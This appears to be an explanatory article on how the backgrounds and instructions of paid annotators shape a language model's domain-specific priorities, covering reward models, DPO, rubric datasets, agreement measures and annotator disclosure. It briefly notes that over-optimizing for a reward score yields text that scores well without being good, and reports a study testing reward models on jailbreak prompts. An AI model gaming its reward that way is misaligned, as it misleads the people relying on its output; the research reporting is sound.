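# How annotators' backgrounds shape an AI model's priorities in medicine, law and creative writing

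## What are context-specific priorities, and how do human labels teach them?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and the assistants companies build on these models learn part of their behaviour from people. Developers pay these people, called annotators, to write good answers, choose the better of two answers, or write criteria for grading answers. The annotators who label one dataset or one kind of task form an annotator pool. Their judgments matter most when a question has more than one acceptable answer, because someone then has to decide what a good answer should put first.

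Suppose a person tells an assistant that she has had a dull headache for four days and asks if she can keep taking ibuprofen. One answer starts by urging her to see a doctor and lists the symptoms that would make the visit urgent. Another starts with the usual limits on dose and duration and mentions the doctor last. Both can be accurate. A tenant asks whether he can stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the heating. The assistant can reply that the law varies from place to place and that he should consult a lawyer, or it can advise him to give written notice, keep records and go on paying until he knows the local rule, because withholding rent can end in eviction. A writer asks for the opening paragraph of a story about a man clearing out his dead father's house. The assistant can write clear, orderly prose, or it can leave the death unmentioned and break off its sentences, at the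 risk of losing the reader.

The answers in each pair weigh competing aims differently: caution against directness, hedging against advice, and clarity against risk-taking. Accuracy does not settle any of these choices. *Context-specific priorities* are the weights a model gives to such aims within one *domain*, meaning one kind of task.

Models do have context-specific priorities. *Values in the Wild* (2025) examined the values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expressed in real conversations. Some values related to service and competence appeared everywhere, but many were tied to particular tasks, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in the analysis of controversial events. This pattern doesn't show why the values differ by task. Relationship advice may simply call for talk of boundaries, or the people who labelled it may have liked such talk.

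Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a scoring model in which the weights are visible. One part rates an answer on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Another part uses only the prompt to give each objective a weight, and the weights sum to one. They reason that safety should get a large weight when a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe answer, but not when the prompt is a mathematics problem. The model learned these weights from records of human and machine preferences.

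A made-up example shows how changing only the weights on two aims can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the cautious headache answer scores 0.9 for caution and 0.3 for directness, and the direct one scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on caution and 0.3 on directness, the cautious answer wins by 0.72 to 0.55. With the weights swapped, the direct answer wins by 0.75 to 0.48.

### From raw text to a ranked answer

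Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

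Pretraining probably gives a model some context-specific priorities. Advice to see a doctor is common in hospital leaflets and rare on writing forums, so a model may lean towards caution in medicine before its developer hires any annotators. But the same pretraining text also includes blunt replies from strangers about ibuprofen, and later training can still shift the model considerably towards either the cautious or the blunt style.

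The classic method for that later training comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it at OpenAI to make InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. This is the most direct way for a person to pass on a priority. If an annotator always advises seeing a doctor in the first sentence, the model has examples of putting that advice first.

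Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of a further 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and records of which answer an annotator preferred in each pair are called *preference data*. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", but Lambert notes that they commonly reduce the rating to a binary signal before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

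An annotator's choice between two answers can teach a model only about the ways they differ. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a study of seven feedback datasets, distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both answers to the headache question urge a visit to the doctor, the annotator's choice doesn't show how much they value that advice. So whoever picks the prompts and generates the candidate answers also influences the model's priorities.

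People cannot rank every answer that a model will ever produce. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from the preference data to score answers as the annotators would. Most of these rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, and σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is σ(0) = 0.5. If the cautious headache answer scores one point more than the direct one, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so an annotator should choose the cautious answer about 73 times in 100. With a lead of two points, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probabilities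 to the choices the annotators made.

The formula also converts choices into scores. If a pool of annotators picks the cautious answer 73 times in 100, the reward model learns to score it about one point higher than the alternative. If the pool picks it 40 times in 100, the model learns to score it 0.4 points lower. The formula has no term for who made each choice, so a pool split into two firm camps can produce the same score as one in which everyone wavers.

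A reward model predicts which of two answers a person will choose from the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every medical answer changes no prediction. A priority is context-specific only if the domain changes how much some feature of an answer affects its score. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a constructed example in which a summary should be shorter than a piece of creative writing, so a cut that improves the summary can spoil the creative piece. To learn a priority like this, the reward model needs comparisons from both domains, and it will learn each domain's rule from whoever labelled that domain's comparisons.

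In the last stage of the recipe, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version, because optimizing too hard for the score produces text that scores well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the contractors' judgments shaped the model's answers to thousands of questions that no contractor had judged.

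*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces each answer's score with the change in that answer's probability since DPO training began.

Many developers now also train with *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria, written in advance, for grading an answer. Lambert reprints one for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It has five hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and five looser principles, such as using engaging language. Other rubrics assign points to each criterion. A rubric writer who gives five points for urging a doctor's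 visit and two for stating the dose limit has set the priority before grading begins, so the background that matters is the rubric writer's. That writer is often another language model, which makes the human influence less direct but doesn't necessarily remove it.

### What "background" covers

An annotator's "background" can mean several things. It can mean demographics, such as gender, age, ethnicity, country and political leaning. It can mean professional training, as when a nurse and an accountant read the same answer about ibuprofen. It can also mean the job itself, with its written instructions, pay and client. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depended on the instructions, on the work being paid and on who gave the orders, and that the contractors' identity, beliefs, culture and personal history may also have affected their value judgments.

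The instructions given to annotators deserve more attention than they usually get. InstructGPT often hedged. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors and offered several outcomes, though the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged because they had instructed contractors to reward "epistemic humility", or candour about what one does not know. They did not test this. If they were right, it would be a mistake to attribute the hedging to the contractors' culture or temperament.

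In the same project, the researchers also changed the order of priorities between training and evaluation. During training, they asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since that was what they really cared about. The same contractor could therefore rank the same two answers differently under the two sets of instructions. Hiring also favoured the researchers' preferences, because candidates were selected partly on how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. How far such pressure shapes the labels is unknown. Lambert lists whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values as one of the field's open questions.

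Unlike demographics or instructions, professional training changes what a person is able to notice. A doctor may spot that an answer omits a dangerous drug interaction, while a layperson may prefer that answer because it reads well. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, which helps prevent uninformed labels but also leaves fewer labels on hard medical and legal questions.

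It is important to distinguish these causes because they have different remedies. If a model hedges on legal questions because annotators followed a guideline to reward hedging, recruiting a more varied pool under the same guideline may do little. A new guideline may not be enough if the model hedges because the annotators were lawyers, whose profession makes them wary of giving informal advice. In practice, the causes tend to occur together. A project that recruits doctors, for example, gets people with a certain income and education, pays them a different rate from other annotators and probably gives them different instructions.

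### How researchers measure agreement

Any claim that annotators differ needs a measure of how much they differ, and the obvious one, the share of items on which two people agree, flatters them. Two annotators who each favour caution most of the time will often coincide even if neither has looked closely at the answers. An *agreement coefficient* corrects for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is

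κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. To get p_e, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, one multiplies the two annotators' rates of use for each category and adds up the products.

Suppose Ana and Ben both judge the same 100 pairs of medical answers, each with a cautious answer and a direct one. Ana picks the cautious answer 80 times and Ben 70 times. They both pick the cautious answer on 60 pairs and the direct one on 10, so they agree on 70% of pairs. Given how often each picks the cautious answer, they would agree on 62% by chance (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so their actual agreement is only 8 percentage points higher. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21.

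Kappa can hide a priority that annotators share. Suppose the researcher records only whether Ana and Ben chose the answer on the left or the right, with the order shuffled so that each side comes up half the time. Chance agreement is now 0.5, and kappa rises to 0.40 for exactly the same judgments. Kappa was lower in the first calculation because it treated Ana and Ben's shared lean towards caution as chance agreement, even though a model can learn that kind of lean as a priority.

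Krippendorff's alpha, another common coefficient, compares observed disagreement (D_o) with expected disagreement (D_e): α = 1 − D_o / D_e. It can handle many annotators and missing data, so it suits large projects where no one person labels everything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the usual rule that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and above 0.8 is strong. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, points out that not all researchers accept such cut-offs, and that some consider them too rigid for subjective tasks. He adds that low agreement can come from vague instructions or poorly prepared annotators as well as from real differences of view.

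InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement was one half, that is a kappa of about 0.45. Most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor because of cost, so the data usually don't show where two contractors would have disagreed. Even high agreement within one pool of annotators would not show whether a different pool would have chosen the other answer.

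### The chain from pool to user

A model's caution in medicine or its taste in fiction could come from the task or from the people who labelled its training data. For the labellers to be the cause, the pools must differ between domains and must judge the same answers differently. Training must then preserve that difference in what the finished model writes. This harms people only if the resulting priorities serve some users worse than others, such as members of a minority whose circumstances or tastes the labellers did not share. No single study appears to have tested all of these steps, and evidence for one step can be mistaken for evidence about the next.

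*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three sets of human preference data and found that annotators favoured mostly similar traits across them. Politeness was an exception. Annotators in MultiPref and PRISM favoured politer answers, with strengths of 0.14 and 0.15 on the study's scale, but the figure was only 0.01 in general data from an "arena", where users compare answers from rival models. What a model can learn from human labels therefore varies by dataset. But the datasets differ in their prompts and candidate answers as well as their annotators, and any of these could explain the gap.

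Some early evidence, however, suggests that it matters little which contractors on a team label the training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out, slightly below the 72.4% for contractors whose labels were used in training. But the team was small, mostly English-speaking and chosen by a common screening test, so the result is weak evidence about how labels from physicians and novelists would differ in their effects.

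That last comparison is hard to make with ordinary data, because physicians mostly label medicine and novelists mostly label fiction. When each domain has its own pool of annotators, domain and pool are *confounded*, and researchers cannot tell from the labels alone which of the two produced the priority.

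## Who labels medical, legal and creative tasks, and how much of this is published?

The effects of domain and annotator pool are confounded only if developers send medical, legal and creative work to different people, which they have not always done. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors worked on prompts of every kind. OpenAI published a short survey of them, and among the 19 who answered, the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. A model trained on such a team's labels might still learn to be careful in medicine and bold in fiction, but a difference between pools could hardly be the cause, because the same people labelled both.

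Developers have since begun to pay for professional judgment. The Information, a technology news outlet, reports that AI companies' demand for data has increased sales at start-ups that contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. Two people familiar with the finances of one of these start-ups, Handshake, put its gross revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier. The figure covers all of Handshake's AI training work, so the share that goes to doctors or lawyers is unknown.

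Hiring by profession gives each domain its own pool of annotators, but these companies supply annotators from several professions. A doctor and a lawyer working through the same company may follow similar instructions and use similar interfaces, which would make the two pools less different than their professional training suggests.

Academic research has moved in the same direction. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from the main conferences and journal in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. Researchers recruited crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, for 46.7% of tasks between 2018 and 2021 and 25.0% between 2022 and 2025. Over the same periods, the share of tasks done by people with specialist knowledge rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. Part of the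 reason is that tasks anyone could do fell from 58.5% to 32.2% of the total. "Specialist" here includes linguists and NLP researchers as well as doctors and lawyers.

### The doctors behind the medical datasets

The best-known pool of medical annotators wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, most of which a language model generated, and each has its own rubric. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, describes the group as 262 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, one researcher called the breadth "amazing" and said the group also covered 49 languages.

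However, very different groups of doctors could produce these totals. For example, 203 of the doctors could come from one country and one from each of the other 59. The Becker's article *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* names 13 doctors from the HealthBench report, all at American hospitals such as Stanford and Mount Sinai. Becker's is a trade publication for American health systems, so its list is no guide to the overall balance of countries.

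Some of the doctors also graded models' answers. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, HealthBench includes a file of 29,511 answers and 60,896 doctors' grades, or about two per answer. Two grades are enough to show that doctors disagree, but a researcher would also need to know each grader's country to find out whether Nigerian and American doctors consistently grade differently.

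OpenAI has continued to work with the group. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 doctors who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers, an average of up to about 2,700 each. They judge whether an answer is accurate, clear and complete, whether it is "appropriately cautious", and whether it should more directly encourage someone to seek care. The headache example involves these same priorities. These few hundred doctors help set the balance between caution and directness for the more than 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week. The company says how many countries, languages and specialties the doctors represent, but gives no breakdown by gender, age or ethnicity.

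HealthBench has had one successor so far, HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026 with contributions from 190 doctors in 50 countries. *InclusionMed* (2026), another collection of medical tests, describes HealthBench Professional's 525 cases as clinicians' professional queries, each with a rubric written by doctors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors also wrote the conversations, and about a third of the examples come from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. Because the annotators share a profession with the intended users, they are better judges of what those users need, but their scores are poor evidence of how an answer should treat a worried patient.

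The Chinese dataset *ClinConsensus* gives more detail about its doctors' careers. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) invited doctors in China to write its 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. The work involved 141 doctors in three teams. The largest team, which produced about 1,800 of the cases, consisted of 100 specialists from tertiary hospitals, the highest tier in the Chinese system, and 19 more senior doctors who checked their work. It had no clinic doctors from poor rural counties, who might set different priorities, for example about when a long journey to hospital is worthwhile.

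A separate group of 135 doctors, 80 of them residents (doctors still in training), helped set the scoring threshold. Some wrote answers to a sample of 285 cases, and others scored those answers against the rubrics. So senior specialists mostly decided what an answer should contain, and a mostly junior group helped decide how much of that content it needed to earn credit. Both groups are "physicians" in a short description of the dataset, but they differ in age and experience, and probably in how they approach a case.

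### The lawyers and the readers

The main legal example is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding the weaknesses in a motion. The tasks come from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. Fifty-one American lawyers judged AI-written answers, partly by rubric and partly by choosing the better of two.

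Eleven of the lawyers work at two large US firms and took part through their firms' pro bono programmes. The other 40, whose backgrounds are more mixed, came through Snorkel AI, a company that supplies expert data. The lawyers reported between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Seven in ten practise litigation and six in ten handle transactions (many do both), while a third work in labour and employment law. Yang and colleagues list titles, experience and practice areas but not gender, age or ethnicity.

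Former lawyers from large firms devised Harvey's tasks, and legal experts wrote the rubrics before the 51 annotators saw them. The published biographical details cover only the annotators, so readers know less about the experts whose criteria shaped the rubric scores.

The clearest example in creative writing is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), in which two pools of readers compared short literary passages by people and by AI models, all in the style of well-known authors. One pool was 28 readers trained in leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual advanced degree for writers in the United States. The other was 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The MFA-trained readers had also written the human passages, although none judged their own. Their preferences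 often differed from those of the general readers, so a developer's choice between the two pools would matter.

The table sets these pools side by side.

| Dataset or study | Number and profession | Country and recruitment | Background described | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 doctors | 60 countries; OpenAI's network of doctors | Total countries, languages and specialties; some names | Evaluation; outside researchers have also trained on it |
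| HealthBench Professional | 190 doctors | 50 countries; OpenAI | Total countries | Evaluation |
| ClinConsensus | 141 doctors for the cases, 135 for the threshold | China; invitation from the researchers | Rank; for some, degree and hospital tier | Evaluation; doctors' labels also trained a grading model |
| JudgmentBench | 51 lawyers | United States; 11 from two large firms, 40 through Snorkel AI | Title, experience, practice area | Evaluation |
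| Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers | 28 writers | Leading US writing programmes | Degree | Evaluation |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers | 516 members of the public | Prolific | College education | Evaluation |

In these datasets, each domain does have its own pool of annotators. Doctors judged medicine, lawyers judged law, and no pool in the table judged a second domain. But the pools differ in much more than profession. Comparing HealthBench with JudgmentBench would also mean comparing an international group with an American one, and people who mostly wrote rubrics with people who applied someone else's.

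Pay probably differs as well. Zheng and colleagues estimate that each case took 8 to 16 hours to write and another 2 to 4 to check, and that the whole dataset cost about 1.6 million yuan. That implies a little over 40 yuan an hour, or about six dollars, though they give the cost only as an order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues estimate that the time of the lawyers from Snorkel AI was worth $125 an hour and that of the law-firm lawyers $1,000, but much of this time was unpaid. Nobody knows whether a doctor paid about six dollars an hour and a lawyer who volunteers through a prestigious firm take the same care over a difficult comparison.

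### When a test becomes training data

All the datasets in the table began as evaluation sets, which are used to measure a model after training. The table therefore shows who writes and marks the tests. The people who labelled a commercial model's training data may be quite different, and developers publish much less about them.

Criteria written to test models can also be used to train them, however. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) split HealthBench's 5,000 conversations into 2,000 for training, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. During training, the language model GPT-4.1 checked each new answer against the doctors' criteria, and the points the doctors had assigned to those criteria determined the reward. This is direct evidence that the priorities of an evaluation's annotators can enter training, although the experiments used fairly small open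 models.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a small language model to grade new answers, using 52,209 examples of their doctors' decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. They did not train a medical assistant on its grades. A developer who did so would pass on the doctors' reading of the criteria, including where they were strict or lenient.

The evidence about ChatGPT itself is less direct. OpenAI says doctors' feedback "informs how ChatGPT responds" and becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria, but it does not say whether those rubrics also supply rewards during training. An OpenAI spokesperson told Becker's that many of the 260 doctors who helped develop ChatGPT Health, the company's health product, had also helped write HealthBench, a test for OpenAI's models. Even if no rubric served as a reward, developers who repeatedly adjust a model and keep the versions that score well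 on a test will move it towards the test writers' priorities.

There is less evidence for law and creative writing. Yang and colleagues suggest that others could train reward models on the lawyers' judgments, but they did no training themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained models on the complete works of particular authors and used the readers' choices only to evaluate the results.

### What research papers report about their annotators

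Commercial developers' records are private, but anyone can check what researchers publish. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read each paper and record what it reported about each annotation task. To test the method, they had people read 41 other papers and settle their disagreements. The model's agreement with the settled answers was 0.606 on Krippendorff's alpha, slightly higher than the 0.585 between two human readers. An alpha of 0.6 is only moderate, so some entries will be wrong, but the method is good enough to show broad patterns.

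For 90.4% of tasks, papers report how researchers recruited annotators, and for 86.0% they report how many items the annotators labelled. They much less often report whether annotators received training (18.7%) or how well they knew the language (24.0%). Researchers released usable guidelines for only 34.1% of tasks, which makes it especially hard to separate an annotator's own priorities from instructions to reward, say, caution.

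Papers state the annotators' expertise for 1,245 (77.5%) of the 1,606 tasks where it could matter. Including the 1,061 tasks for which annotators needed no special knowledge raises the figure to 86.5%.

Papers report demographic information even less often. The table gives the share of tasks for which papers report each detail. The figures for all years combine the counts for the two periods.

| Detail about annotators | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) | All years |
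|---|---|---|---|
| Education or field of study | 22.2% | 47.0% | 39.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The figure for education is probably too high. The researchers told Gemini to count education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts, which accounts for 855 of the 1,064 positive cases. A paper that described its annotators only as "three medical experts" would count. The count for country of residence is also generous, because an indirect clue, such as a job at an American university, was enough.

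Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdsourcing". They warn that the rates may be too high for the field as a whole, because authors who mention annotation that prominently may describe it more fully than others. They did not record ethnicity as a category, so their study doesn't show how often papers report it.

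Some of these omissions matter little. An annotator's age, for example, is unlikely to affect how they mark the verbs in a sentence. But background plainly could matter in papers on subjects such as hate speech, bias and humour. These papers reported demographics somewhat more often than others, but their reporting overall was no better. Fewer than 35% reported that their annotators were native speakers.

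The purpose of the labels made a clearer difference. Researchers building a dataset described their annotators and quality checks more fully than those using people to evaluate a model's output. Rating a model's answers is the closest of these tasks to preference labelling, so documentation is weakest for the task where it would most help explain context-specific priorities.

### Did a checklist help?

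In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors to consider their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved afterwards. They scored each task by the share of relevant details that the paper reported, fitted a trend to the scores from before 2022, and compared later scores with what that trend predicted.

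Scores had risen steadily from 2018 to 2021. They rose modestly again in 2022, then more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate improvement. Every rate in the table above is higher in the later period, but that would be true even if the earlier trend had just continued.

One possible explanation is that the checklist put into writing what many authors had already begun to do. It was based on a checklist that NeurIPS, another large conference, introduced in 2021, so awareness may have spread before the ACL acted. The average may also combine improvements in some kinds of study with declines in others. The researchers considered whether the growing number of poorly documented model evaluations had held the average down. That cannot be the full explanation, because scores for studies that built datasets levelled off at about the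 same time.

The checklist asks authors to think about annotation, but this has not been enough to make them describe their annotators. It may still have had some effect. All the major conferences adopted it at around the same time, so there was no comparable group without it, and reporting might have slowed even more in its absence. The three largest conferences also became more alike after 2022, which suggests that the checklist may have helped set a common standard.

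### Disclosure rules and annotators' privacy

Since 2018, researchers have had two voluntary formats for documenting datasets more fully. Bender and Friedman proposed *data statements*, short descriptions of a language dataset that cover the demographics of the people who wrote the text and those who labelled it. Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets*, a standard set of questions about how a dataset was made, including who collected the data and how they were paid.

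The EU's AI Act goes further on training data in general by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, mainly covers the sources of that content, such as public datasets, scraped websites, users and other AI models. A developer can complete it without giving any annotator's age, country or profession.

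The main argument against requiring more reporting is annotators' right to privacy. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want better reporting but accept that it should not push researchers to collect sensitive information when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe. For example, annotators in some countries could be in danger if their political views became known. Zheng and colleagues withhold doctors' identifiers partly for privacy.

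Small teams make the problem worse. As an example of thorough reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint a 2023 description by Haber and colleagues of 14 annotators who labelled online attacks. It gives the team's gender, age bands, nationalities, languages and ethnicities. This detail is useful, but the description also mentions one annotator from the Indonesian island of Flores, whom anyone who knew the team could probably identify. One member declined to give a nationality and one declined to give an ethnicity, so the researchers at least let people refuse.

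Protecting annotators' privacy rarely requires withholding all information about them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting only what is relevant to the task, with the annotators' consent. Totals are usually enough. The number of women among HealthBench's 262 doctors would reveal far less about any one of them than the names and hospitals that Becker's took from the HealthBench report. Privacy is also no reason to withhold the annotators' instructions or typical pay. Companies may have commercial reasons to keep these secret, as Zheng and colleagues do with their suppliers' contract terms, but that secrecy protects businesses rather than annotators.

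Totals show who was in the pool, but not whether the women in it preferred different answers from the men. To find that out, a researcher needs each label linked to some information about the person who gave it, and this link poses the greatest risk to privacy. In JudgmentBench, for example, five of the lawyers come from a named firm, so adding gender and seniority to each judgment could identify someone. A reasonable compromise would be to replace names with codes, use broad categories, and give the linked data only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Zheng and colleagues already require a signed agreement for access to their full set of cases, so a similar agreement for annotator information seems practical.

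## How can one pool's values become a model's rule for one domain?

Suppose a developer hires two pools of annotators to compare cautious answers with direct ones. Members of pool A favour the cautious answer by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, so they choose it 73% of the time. Members of pool B favour the direct answer by the same margin, so they choose the cautious one 27% of the time. The developer sends every medical prompt to pool A and every legal prompt to pool B, much as real projects send medical prompts to doctors and legal prompts to lawyers.

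The reward model receives each prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the name of the pool. It can still predict the choices, because the prompt indicates which pool made them. Annotators usually chose the cautious answer if the prompt mentioned ibuprofen and the direct one if it mentioned a lease. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the cautious answer one point higher in medicine and one point lower in law. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more cautious about medicine and more direct about law, so each pool's values become the rule for one domain, although nobody decided that they should.

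### How the prompt selects the rule

In most reward models this rule is spread over billions of parameters, where it is hard to find. A *gating network* makes it visible. This is the part of the reward model by Wang and colleagues that sets the weights from the prompt. The model's score for answer y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = w₁(x)·r₁(x, y) + … + w₁₉(x)·r₁₉(x, y)

where r₁ to r₁₉ are the answer's scores on the 19 objectives, corrected for wordiness, and w₁(x) to w₁₉(x) are the weights for that prompt.

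Wang and colleagues first trained the model to predict ratings on each objective. Then they froze that part and trained only the gate, using pairs of answers with a recorded preference. Because the objective scores could no longer change, the gate could fit those preferences only by changing the weight it gave each objective.

The two headache answers show what such a gate would learn from pools A and B. The cautious answer scored 0.9 for caution and 0.3 for directness, and the direct one scored 0.4 and 0.9. If caution has weight w and directness has weight 1 − w, the cautious answer leads by 0.5w − 0.6(1 − w). Multiplying by 5 puts this lead on the Bradley-Terry scale. The 5 is arbitrary, though the real gate learns a multiplier too. A weight of 0.73 on caution reproduces pool A's lead of +1, and a weight of 0.36 reproduces pool B's −1. If the legal answers have the same scores as the medical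 ones, the gate will learn a caution weight of 0.73 for medical prompts and 0.36 for legal prompts.

Wang and colleagues wanted the weights to depend on what the task needs, but they trained the gate on ten preference datasets. Such a gate could also learn which dataset a prompt resembles, and therefore whose choices to predict. It is not possible to tell from the weights alone which of these it learned.

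In *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025) used a model with several "experts", each with its own probabilities for the next words, and a gate that uses the prompt to set how much each expert contributes. They trained a small, old language model, GPT-2, to write positive reviews of films and books. Ordinary DPO reached a sentiment score of 0.603 on films and 0.648 on books, while the version with a trainable gate reached 0.639 and 0.734, even though the gate could tell film prompts from book prompts only about 65% of the time before joint training. The experiment shows that a model can specialise by domain using the prompt alone. It doesn't test conflicting values, because the aim was positive sentiment in both domains.

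Some prompts belong to two domains. A short story about a woman who refuses chemotherapy is creative writing, but it contains medical claims, and the model may apply either pool's rule or a blend of the two. An experiment by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, suggests how unpredictable this can be. They trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs of responses for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The annotators' instructions differed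 between the two sets of labels, but labels from pools with different values could conflict in the same way.

### From a preference to a habit

Pool A chose the direct answer 27% of the time, yet a model trained on its labels may almost never give one. The reason lies in the last stage of training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model:

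new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give the cautious and the direct answer, and the cautious one scores one point higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives the cautious answer 73% of the time, the same share as in the pool. With β = 5, it gives that answer 99% of the time.

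The result also depends on how often the earlier model gave the cautious answer. If it did so one time in ten, training with β = 1 raises that to 23%, and training with β = 5 raises it to 94%. The same labels can therefore lead the model to give the cautious answer some of the time or almost always, depending on β, which has nothing to do with the annotators.

### Task or pool?

Pool A might have favoured caution because its members are cautious people, or because medicine calls for caution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that people may prefer a cautious answer in a safety-critical domain and dislike one in casual conversation. Both explanations fit the example, as does a mixture of the two. The table shows how often annotators would choose the cautious answer under each.

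| Who judges what | Recorded in the data | If only the pool matters | If only the task matters | If both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A, medicine | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pool A, law | no labels | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Pool B, medicine | no labels | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Pool B, law | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The explanations differ only in the two rows for which the developer has no labels. More labels collected in the same way would not show which explanation is correct, because they would all fall in the first and last rows. Training produces the same model whichever explanation is correct, but hiring a new medical pool would change the model's caution only if the pool was part of the cause.

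Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this problem with statistical tools used for medical trials. They treat the prompt and its two answers as a treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome. The data contain each annotator's choices only for the pairs they saw. To estimate what they would have chosen for other pairs, a researcher needs *unconfoundedness*, which means that nothing unrecorded about the annotators affects both the texts they see and the choices they make. If something does, such as their profession, the researcher has to record it and adjust for it. That adjustment requires *overlap*, which means that each kind of annotator has some chance of judging each kind of prompt and answer.

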